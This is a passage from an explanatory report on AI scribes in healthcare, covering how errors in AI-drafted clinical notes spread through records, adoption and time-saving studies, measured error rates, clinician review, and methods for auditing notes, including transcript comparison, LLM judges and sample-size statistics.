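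Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, call this stage the "first mile" of documentation, where a conversation becomes data. They argue that clinicians tend to accept the draft as "the note" unless it contains an obvious error, and that small changes in its wording can then reach quality dashboards, billing levels, disease registries and predictive models. Their paper is a commentary, and they acknowledge that few studies have followed errors through these systems, but the route is easy to trace in the lisinopril case.

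The first copy might be the patient's take-home visit summary, which lists lisinopril as a drug to continue and omits the cough. The billing codes come next. They include high blood pressure but no cough, and an insurer who checks the claim against the note finds that they match. Two months later the patient sees a lung specialist about the cough. The referral letter, which draws on the note, states that she tolerates lisinopril well, so the specialist first looks for causes other than the drug. The specialist repeats the phrase in a letter back to the clinic, which now has it in a new document by a different author.

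A reviewer could now find several documents that agree because they all depend on the same draft, and might mistake them for independent confirmation. Steinkamp and colleagues found that copying between notes was already common before AI scribes. With a scribe, though, software may have written the original sentence, and the doctor who signed it may not remember the remark it left out.

Better coding would not recover information missing from the note. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders assessed 6,110 notes for how well the final billing diagnoses matched the documentation. Afshar and Baumann report that, on a scale from 0 to 10, notes clinicians had written with the scribe scored 6.87 and the others 5.94. The score is useful for billing, but a code can match a note perfectly even when the note is incomplete.

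Togunwa and Platt also suggest that AI errors may be more uniform than human ones and harder to see. A doctor who habitually leaves out incidental symptoms affects her own patients' records, but a widely used template that does the same could make a registry of drug side effects undercount cough across a whole health system. This risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it yet.

Some vendors now use the conversation for more than the note. Shiv Rao, chief executive of the scribe company Abridge, says its product can pick up a doctor's spoken orders and place prescriptions or X-ray requests, according to *The doctor's AI will see you now*, an article in The Infinite Loop, the technology company Nebius's own publication. If the doctor says "let's carry on with the lisinopril", the same software could produce both the note and the order. The two would match, but neither would show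 that the patient had mentioned a cough.

### Summaries and replies

Software also drafts documents from the existing record, such as discharge summaries, which condense the notes and results from a hospital stay. Hospitals keep these sources anyway, so a reviewer can compare the summary with them and detect an omission more easily than in a note that a scribe drafts by listening to a visit. But if nobody recorded a patient's cough in the notes, even an accurate summary will omit it.

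A chart summary gives a doctor the main points of a long record before a visit. It may influence her without becoming part of the record. If the system does not save the summary, a reviewer can read the whole chart and still not know which facts the summary showed her. Generating the summary again later may not reproduce it, because the chart will have grown and the software may have changed.

Draft replies to patients are easier to trace. Suppose the patient asks the clinic in March whether her cough matters, and a nurse sends a reassuring reply drafted by the software. Both messages survive, so a reviewer can see that the clinic knew about the cough. The reviewer would again need the original draft to establish whether the nurse wrote the reassurance or only sent what the software had written.

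### How many doctors use these tools

For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association asked US physicians early that year which AI tools they used in their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 28% used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Use of chart summaries rose faster, from 12% to 28%. Physicians also used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) and to draft replies to patients (19%). Doximity, an online network for doctors, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used AI scribes or other voice-based documentation tools, up from 20% the previous April.

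Use was higher in a later West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 50% of the primary care doctors surveyed had used AI to write clinical notes and 45% had used it to record and transcribe appointments. Some of the difference may be real growth, but a doctor who tried an AI scribe twice would count as having used one and might not describe it as part of her practice.

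Hospitals have moved quickly as well. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, according to the American Hospital Association's survey, even though predictive AI arrived first. Within a hospital, however, use can be uneven. In Rotenstein and colleagues' sample, the share of clinicians with access to an AI scribe ranged from 7% at Mass General Brigham to 64% at Yale New Haven. Some staff at Rome Health still prefer to type or dictate two years after the scribe was introduced, Attilio told TechTarget.

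### What doctors gain

The argument for scribes is that documentation takes up too much of clinicians' time. According to research that Rotenstein and colleagues cite, US physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care. Their own study of 8,581 clinicians compared how working time changed over the same period for the 1,809 who received access to a scribe and for those who did not. Per eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with access spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (about 10%) and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Time spent in the system outside working hours did not change significantly.

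These averages include clinicians who had access to a scribe but hardly used it. Those who used one for at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time. But at four of the five institutions, clinicians chose to take part, and people who expect to benefit from a tool may differ from those who decline it.

Randomised trials address that problem, and their results on time spent writing notes are mixed. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a competing product called Nabla, or work as usual for two months. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those working as usual, while those with DAX showed no significant change. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, which would have diluted any effect. Burnout and workload scores tended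 to improve with both products, although the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

The Wisconsin trial enrolled 66 clinicians for 24 weeks and introduced the scribe to three groups in turn, in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and that clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes. An apparent half-hour reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations. Professional fulfilment hardly changed.

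Studies with weaker designs have found larger effects on burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians at six US health systems, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no comparison group, so some of that fall could reflect the novelty of the tool or an easier month. Even in the randomised trials, clinicians knew whether they had a scribe when they rated their own exhaustion.

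*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review that includes 13 studies of AI scribes, rates the certainty of the time savings as low. The pooled estimate favours scribes, but its margin of error includes no saving. For burnout, the range of results expected in a new setting also includes no benefit. Most of the evidence concerns two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot.

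Hospitals have reasons to buy AI scribes besides the time saved, which is modest on average. The University of Wisconsin's health system reduced the number of clinicians using remote "virtual scribes" from 250 to 35 and cut those costs by $4.4 million, according to Afshar and Baumann. Of the ten trial participants they interviewed, seven were very positive, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the software. In separate interviews, patients described their clinicians as more attentive.

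*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which clinicians using AI scribes spent modestly less time on documentation but produced longer notes. A longer draft takes more time to check properly, and a fall in total documentation time does not show whether doctors spent less time typing or less time checking.

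## Error counts in AI-written notes, 2025 and 2026

The more often draft notes are wrong, the more checking they need. Auditors, researchers and a patient watchdog have checked AI-written notes for errors, and the published rates range from 1.5% to 96.5%. The lowest rate is a share of sentences and the highest is a share of whole notes, and the reviewers also applied very different standards.

### Ontario's procurement tests

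Supply Ontario, a provincial procurement agency in Canada, keeps a list of approved AI scribes that doctors and clinics can buy. While choosing the vendors, it sent all the bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders sent back the notes their software produced, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario made the evaluators' comments public in May 2026 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

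All 20 approved systems made errors. Nine fabricated content, such as a therapy referral that nobody in the recording had mentioned or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, including six that missed them in both.

These figures count systems, not notes, and each system was tested on only two conversations, so a doctor cannot use them to estimate how many of her own notes would name the wrong drug. The tests may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes without the evaluators watching. The vendors signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditor points out that they could have run the recordings several times or altered the results.

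Accuracy counted for little in the choice of vendors. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. There was no minimum accuracy score, so a vendor could get zero and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. The auditor recommended a higher weight and a minimum score. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weight, saying that its criteria together gave accuracy, security and bias enough importance. It agreed to set minimum thresholds in future AI procurements and to explore whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Doctors were already supposed to review notes under OntarioMD's guidelines, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

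Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose in testing, not real-world use, and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). Physicians interviewed for *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) made a similar point. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, added that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had since become much more accurate. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. Doctors writing in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* were more concerned that the agency had relied on what vendors reported about themselves without checking it independently.

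Crawford is right that the tests do not show errors in any patient's record. But Supply Ontario approved the tested systems for use with patients, so his defence depends on how many errors doctors catch.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

Li's point about old models applies less to a test from August 2026. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes, most of them in August and the rest in June. None involved a real patient. In 57 consultations, UK clinicians talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated US visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two of the products listened to replayed audio. The third received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, using different templates. The researchers gave none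 of the products a patient record.

The researchers used AI models to find the errors. Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes it looked for one particular type of error, and in the last it looked for any others. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then reviewed each of these with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This panel accepted 618 findings, about one in ten of those it reviewed. Because several passes could report the same error, the researchers estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

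An error in this study is therefore a mismatch between note and transcript that a hostile reviewer could not explain away. The panel found at least one error in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The share of notes with an error was 21.3% for one product and just over 40% for each of the other two, but the researchers warn against ranking them because the products received the consultations in different ways.

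About a third of the findings were incorrect statements, 29% were additions and 23% were omissions. More findings concerned allergies and medication than any other subject. One note halved a paracetamol dose. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient was taking with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might withhold aspirin from that patient during a heart attack. Two products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

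One error fitted none of the published categories. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately changed her mind and chose a brace for the arm. Two of the products recorded the splint as treatment given, one with the words "Thumb spica applied". They had recorded a withdrawn proposal as her decision, which differs from inventing a treatment she never mentioned. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and could wrongly conclude that the note was correct. All 11 findings of this kind came from a single consultation, so they cannot show how often the error happens.

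### What "one note in three" means

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's work without knowing which findings it had accepted. The first, a physician and one of the paper's authors, agreed with 20 of 21 accepted findings. The second, who had no other part in the study, agreed with all 12 that she saw. This suggests that few of the 618 findings are false alarms. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. Together, they dismissed only one of 46 items. They may have been inclined to accept anything presented as an error, or the panel may have been stricter than a practising clinician would be.

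The researchers then tested how much the results depended on the reviewing standard. They had Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, using the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor. The share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% under the strict instruction to 79.0% under the lenient one, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.5 on its own flagged 54.8% of the notes under the strict instruction. Fox and colleagues do not regard any of these figures as the true rate.

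"One note in three" means that about a third of these test drafts contained at least one error that survived a strict review by AI models. The figure does not apply to patients' records, because no doctor had edited the drafts. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations, ranging from 43.4% for the UK recordings to 13.5% for the smallest group that the researchers wrote. A scribe might not invent identities and dates in a clinic where it can read the patient's name, sex and visit date from the record. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%.

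The study graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The earlier steps had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion does not apply to all scribe errors. The researchers work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading buyers that error rates need careful measurement. They have published their prompts and findings so others can repeat the method, but the vendors' terms did not allow them to release the notes.

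This method is likely to undercount omissions such as the missing cough. The panel accepted 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can check a wrong dose against the transcript, but must judge whether a missing remark belonged in the note. In the lisinopril case, a panel told to reject whatever it could might well have dismissed the cough, which the patient herself blamed on dust, as a passing comment.

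### Comparisons with notes written by people

Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes of the same consultations, so they could not tell whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors. They instead cite a 2026 comparison by Reddy and colleagues, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes on the same five standardised primary care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI notes scored lower on every measure.

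TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* describes what appears to be the same study. Clinicians and AI scribes worked from the same audio, some of which included background noise, speech muffled by face masks, or non-native English speakers. The AI scribes performed less consistently than the clinicians in these conditions. TechTarget names the journal as *JAMA Network Open*, but Fox and colleagues cite *Annals of Internal Medicine*, with volume and page numbers.

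The AI and human notes were based on the same audio, so neither side had easier patients. But the raters did not count errors. They scored the general quality of the notes with a modified version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire covering qualities such as accuracy, completeness and organisation. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which pairs of ratings of the same 220 emergency notes hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.07. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between AI and human notes rather than create one, so the result still counts against the AI scribes. The human notes may have been better than usual, though, if people took more care in a test than a doctor does between appointments.

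One vendor's own evaluation, also cited by Fox and colleagues, found unsupported content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reviewed 27 sources, only one of which studied note quality in an emergency department. That study compared an AI scribe with human scribes, people employed to write notes for doctors, across 710 real visits. The notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children.

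In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, 55% of the 141 who used an AI scribe rated its notes better than their standard ones. However, these doctors had chosen to keep using the product, and they were not comparing the notes with recordings.

### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes notice errors after a note has passed the doctor's review. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), from Healthwatch England, the country's statutory patient watchdog, draws on 44 accounts that members of the public chose to send in. One patient, who is a healthcare professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written summary. The clinic eventually corrected it but told the patient it was a typing error. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read the AI-generated notes of an appointment and did not recognise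 in them what they had meant to say. One person gave praise, saying their clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones.

At the end of August, press coverage described more of the watchdog's cases. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning that the patient did not have a kind of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with a diagnosis of the condition. Another scribe recorded the wrong drug, one with a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had advised continuing Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

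Self-selected stories cannot give an error rate, and Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. The cases show that some errors reach documents that patients receive, and there may be many more that patients never see or cannot recognise. Healthwatch England also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably involved no scribe, but patients who don't know that one was used have less reason to check the note for its mistakes.

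### Why the rates differ

Fox and colleagues cite several other counts that help explain the wide range. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians assessed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own patients' visits and found accidental omissions in 18%. In a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues, 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and judged that 1.47% contained unsupported content.

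| Count | Material | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | Drafts of two simulated visits | A prescribed drug recorded as a different one | 12 of 20 systems |
| Fox and colleagues, strict review | Drafts of simulated visits | A mismatch that the panel could not defensibly reject | 31.3% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues, lenient review | A sample of the same drafts | Anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% of notes |
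| Taylor and colleagues | AI-drafted notes of real visits | An accidental omission noticed by the physician | 18% of notes |
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes written by language models | Unsupported content in a sentence | 1.47% of sentences |

The error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Suppose a note has 40 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing unsupported content, independently of the others. About 45% of such notes would contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.9853^40). Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that share. Even so, a vendor could truthfully advertise an error rate below 2% for a product that makes mistakes in a large share of its notes.

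Results can be much closer when studies use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, near the 18% in Taylor and colleagues' pilot, although one team used an AI panel on simulated visits and the other asked physicians about their own patients. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because both methods probably missed some omissions.

Severity thresholds can change an error rate just as much. In one vendor study, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences as errors. For example, if a patient takes lisinopril and the note lists high blood pressure that nobody mentioned during the visit, a strict reviewer would flag the diagnosis as unsupported, while a lenient one would accept it as an obvious inference.

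Simulated visits let researchers run the same conversation through every product and know what was said. But real consultations are longer and messier and cover more specialties, so error rates in clinics could be higher, or lower where the scribe has access to the patient's record. An evaluation of four products at an English hospital trust, which Fox and colleagues cite, found that accuracy varied more with the clinical setting than with the product.

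Errors in drafts also differ from errors in signed notes. Fox and colleagues and the Ontario evaluators judged text that no doctor had corrected, while Healthwatch England's cases are errors that remained after the clinician's check. The value of that check is the reduction in errors from draft to signed note.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Regulators and buyers rely heavily on clinicians to review AI-written notes. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues note that the regulator's reasoning depends on that review.

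Doctors do correct some errors. In the Melbourne emergency department study, Akhlaghi and colleagues found hundreds of places where doctors had restored information that the scribe left out. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician at North York General Hospital, told Glauser that he had corrected a note that gave an Iranian patient's country of origin as Iraq, and another that described a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol. But doctors cannot report errors they don't notice, so accounts like these don't measure the proportion of errors that doctors miss.

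Measuring that proportion requires clinicians to review, at their normal speed, drafts with known errors, some perhaps planted by the researchers. Fox and colleagues propose such a study using their own notes. Their two clinicians judged errors that someone had already pointed out, which is much easier than finding them, so those judgments can't be used to measure the proportion.

In a 2026 vendor preprint by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have flagged things they considered acceptable. A second preprint by Bergman and colleagues suggests that disagreement over what counts as an error is part of the explanation. Ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement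 scored only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

A hospital that keeps both the draft and the signed note can also measure how often doctors sign a draft without changing it. However, a doctor may leave a draft unchanged because she read it carefully and found it correct, or because she never read it. An edit also proves little about the rest of the note. The doctor in the lisinopril case corrected one digit, so her note would count as edited even though she missed the cough. In the emergency department study that Wolfe and Welsh summarise, physicians added more text to notes when they used the AI scribe than when they had a human one. For adult patients, they spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with the AI scribe, compared with 1.8 with a human. Those physicians were not simply accepting the drafts, but the extra work does not show how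 many errors remained when they signed.

Clinicians' checking of AI-written notes may weaken over time. Fox and colleagues report that participants at a workshop held by the British regulator warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, told TechTarget that the time saved on writing is now spent on reviewing, and that expectations of greater efficiency may leave doctors less time to review. She finds subtle mistakes harder to catch than obvious ones. When one of her patients said she could try eating more meat, the AI scribe recorded that the patient was vegetarian.

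Clinicians who defend scribes have found ways to make errors less likely. Li repeats important details back to his patients, and others spell out drug names or give both the brand and the generic name. This should help the software transcribe drug names correctly, but it cannot help with a remark that the doctor overlooked. Ian Pun, a family physician in Ontario who built his own scribe, told Glauser that it does not fabricate content when he instructs it to use only the transcript, and called hallucination a "perpetual myth". That may be true of his scribe, but commercial products fabricated content in both the Ontario tests and the study by Fox and colleagues. Andrews wants vendors to share responsibility for accuracy with the clinicians who sign the notes.

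### Harm to patients

None of these counts measures how many patients were harmed. The Ontario auditor warns that inaccurate notes could lead to inadequate or harmful treatment, and the critical grades in Fox and colleagues' study also describe possible consequences. In the UK survey, 45 of the 141 scribe users reported errors often or always, and 20 of those 45 described errors with significant to critical implications. These are the doctors' own assessments and do not establish that any patient received the wrong treatment.

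The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from individual cases and mostly concerns distress. The patient who received the wrong diagnosis told Healthwatch England it was very traumatising. An injury would be harder to trace to a scribe, because someone would have to show that the draft was wrong, that a clinician relied on it, and that the patient would otherwise have received different care. In the lisinopril case, the hospital would probably record a fall after a coughing fit. If the recording and transcript were gone, nobody would have reason to count it as a scribe error. A low number of reported injuries would therefore be weak evidence that scribes are safe.

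## How AI-written notes are audited

An audit needs a stated standard, but the standard for AI-written notes is often unclear. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, found that documents on AI scribes rely on clinicians to verify notes but differ on which errors clinicians should catch. A clinic therefore has to decide for itself what counts as an error. Its choice of audit methods then depends on which files it has kept.

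### Comparing the note with the transcript

The most direct method is to compare the note with a transcript of the visit, claim by claim. The auditor splits the note into single statements, such as "takes lisinopril" and "tolerates it well", and looks in the transcript for words that support each one. This catches invented findings, wrong doses and reversed answers. To find omissions, the auditor must instead list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study did both checks and found that 3.45% of transcript sentences contained something the note had left out, according to Fox and colleagues.

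Transcripts can contain wrong words and wrong speaker labels, both of which Nolan and Burke (2026) counted in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*. An auditor should therefore also listen to at least some of the recordings. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* examines a way to choose them, which is to run several speech-recognition models and send people the cases where the models disagree. The auditor also shouldn't assume that a statement with no support in the transcript is false, since the doctor may have taken it from the chart or seen it during the examination.

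A clinician-written note is a poor substitute for the transcript when checking an AI note, though researchers often use one as an answer key. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their "one note in three" study, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of simulated consultations. By their strict count, every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, with an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the US one.

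Auditors also need written rules for grading how serious an error is. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details without such rules, their agreement was barely better than chance (0.18, where 1 is complete agreement). A different pair of models, using a rubric, reached 0.66. A clinician from outside the study later applied the rubric to 12 errors and gave the same grade to nine and a neighbouring grade to the other three.

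### Quality scales

Raters can apply a quality scale such as the PDQI-9 using only the note, so the method still works after the clinic has deleted the recording. However, raters can judge from the note alone whether it is clear and consistent, but they cannot tell whether it is true.

Scales are useful for comparing products or finding notes that are bloated or badly organised. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, for example, physicians' notes scored modestly higher on average than an AI scribe's. Scales are much worse at finding individual errors, because one missing symptom barely changes an average over nine qualities. The scores also depend on the raters, who hardly agreed in the emergency department study described earlier, and on the design of the scale. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation in which agreement changed when the researchers reduced a five-point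 scale to three points.

Language models can apply such scales. *Artificial Authority* describes a test of the PDSQI-9, a related scale for summaries of patient records. A model's scores agreed well with clinicians' (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect), and it took 22 seconds per summary instead of about ten minutes. But because the model scores summaries much as clinicians do, a single omission still has little effect on the score.

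### Source links and edit histories

Scribe software can link each sentence of a draft note to the transcript passage it came from. In *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, Smith and Judeh (2026) argue that without such evidence, reviewers cannot tell why a statement is in the record. Links make a claim-by-claim check faster because the auditor doesn't have to search for each source, but they work only as long as someone keeps the transcript.

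A link between a sentence in the note and a related passage in the source doesn't prove that the passage supports the sentence. In one case, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and then withdrew the proposal, but two AI scribes recorded the splint as treatment given. That false entry could still have linked to the clinician's own words. Links also don't reveal omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the note to link from.

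If the clinic has kept both the draft and the signed note, an auditor can compare them to see what doctors changed and find a product's recurring errors. In Melbourne, this comparison showed that most of what emergency doctors added was in the transcript but had been left out of the draft. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced passages, they added words expressing uncertainty more often than they removed them. The drafts may have sounded too certain, although the study did not establish whether the original or the edited wording was right. The size of the change also differed between vendors, so a hospital could raise the issue with its own vendor. But comparing drafts with signed notes cannot reveal errors that the doctor missed.

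### Checking by a second language model

People cannot check every note against its transcript, so developers use a second language model, often called an "LLM judge", to do it. How well it works depends on what it compares the note with and on the type of error.

VeriFact, developed at Stanford, checks a text against the patient's existing record (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). A language model first splits the text into simple statements. VeriFact then retrieves the most relevant facts from the record for each statement, up to 50 in the best versions, and the model labels the statement supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact labelled this not supported because the nursing notes listed a procedure as the reason.

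To test the system, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a language model. For the AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of statements, whereas the clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%. According to Fox and colleagues, the best result in the published version of the study was 93.2%. Other developers can test their checkers on the same statements, which are available in PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

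Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but their comparison favors the software. They measured VeriFact against a consensus, in which voting had removed individual clinicians' mistakes, but measured clinicians against one another, with those mistakes still present. They also compared VeriFact's 92.7% agreement on whole sentences with clinicians' 88.5% agreement on single claims. On whole sentences, clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time. On single claims, VeriFact scored 88.8%, about the same as clinicians.

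Most of the statements were also supported, and these are easy to judge. Agreement among the clinicians was only 31% to 34% on statements that at least one of them had labelled as not supported. Selecting statements this way is bound to lower agreement, but these are the ones an auditor cares about most. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a similar figure, 93.1% agreement with physicians, but for answers to surgical patients' questions, so it does not show how well a model checks notes.

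VeriFact treats the existing record as true and does not check for omissions. It also suits a discharge summary better than a note from a new visit. If a scribe had correctly recorded the new cough, VeriFact would probably have labelled it as not addressed, because nothing earlier in the chart mentioned it. An old note that the patient tolerated lisinopril would have counted as support for the misleading sentence.

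A checker with the transcript could in principle find omissions, and Fox and colleagues tested whether it does. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error, which was a removed fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They measured how often each of eight versions of a checker gave the flawed note the worse score; guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

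In a clinic, the checker has no perfect copy of the note to compare against. The two versions of the checker that caught the most omissions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete notes. Rewording the instructions, repeating the check and letting software rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable checker. According to the researchers, omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave the model no text to compare with the transcript.

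Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each was in the note. One version of this method uses separate steps, grades each fact's importance and flags a note only if a critical fact is missing. The other gives a model a single long instruction and more room to reason. Both were also tested on 261 notes that commercial scribes had written from simulated visits.

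| | Separate steps | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete constructed notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Scribe notes with a confirmed omission that it flagged | 51.7% | 85.1% |
| Scribe notes with no confirmed error that it flagged | 22.4% | 44.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The false-alarm rates on scribe notes are upper limits, because the strict panel that cleared those notes probably missed some real omissions. Even so, a clinic could not reuse the settings from the constructed notes. After the researchers reset the threshold for the single-instruction checker, it flagged 32.2% of the scribe notes that had an omission and 5.2% of the cleared ones. The more expensive method names the missing fact, so the reviewer does not have to reread the whole transcript. But its score detects fabrications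 poorly, because an invented statement does not remove any fact from the note. A clinic would need another checker for those.

The researchers themselves designed the method with separate steps, so their commercial interest matters here too. They have released the test notes, and ordinary checkers also did poorly when the researchers tried a second family of models. However, no outside clinician has confirmed that a good note had to contain the removed facts.

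### How many notes to check

An auditor who finds no serious errors in a sample of notes cannot conclude that the rest have none. If a share *p* of all notes contains a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

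If an auditor checks 100 notes and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of notes with a serious error is 3%. A clinic that writes 20,000 notes a year could therefore have up to 600 with a serious error and still pass such an audit. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 notes with no serious errors, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If the auditor finds one note with a serious error among 100, the bound rises to about 4.7%, or about 930 of the clinic's notes a year.

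This calculation assumes that the auditor notices every serious error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. If auditors catch a third of serious errors and find none in 100 notes, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%, or 1,800 notes a year.

The sample also has to be random. Notes that an auditor picks because a patient complained are worth reading, but they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. A clinic-wide result also does not apply to each doctor. If 20 doctors each contributed five of the 100 notes, a doctor whose five notes are all clean could still have an error rate of up to 45% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so small a sample). A software update can make the sample out of date.

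### Correcting a checker's flag rate

An automated checker can read all 20,000 notes, but the share it flags is not the share with errors. It flags a share of the faulty notes (its sensitivity) and, by mistake, a share of the sound ones (1 − its specificity):

flag rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the corrected error rate:

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

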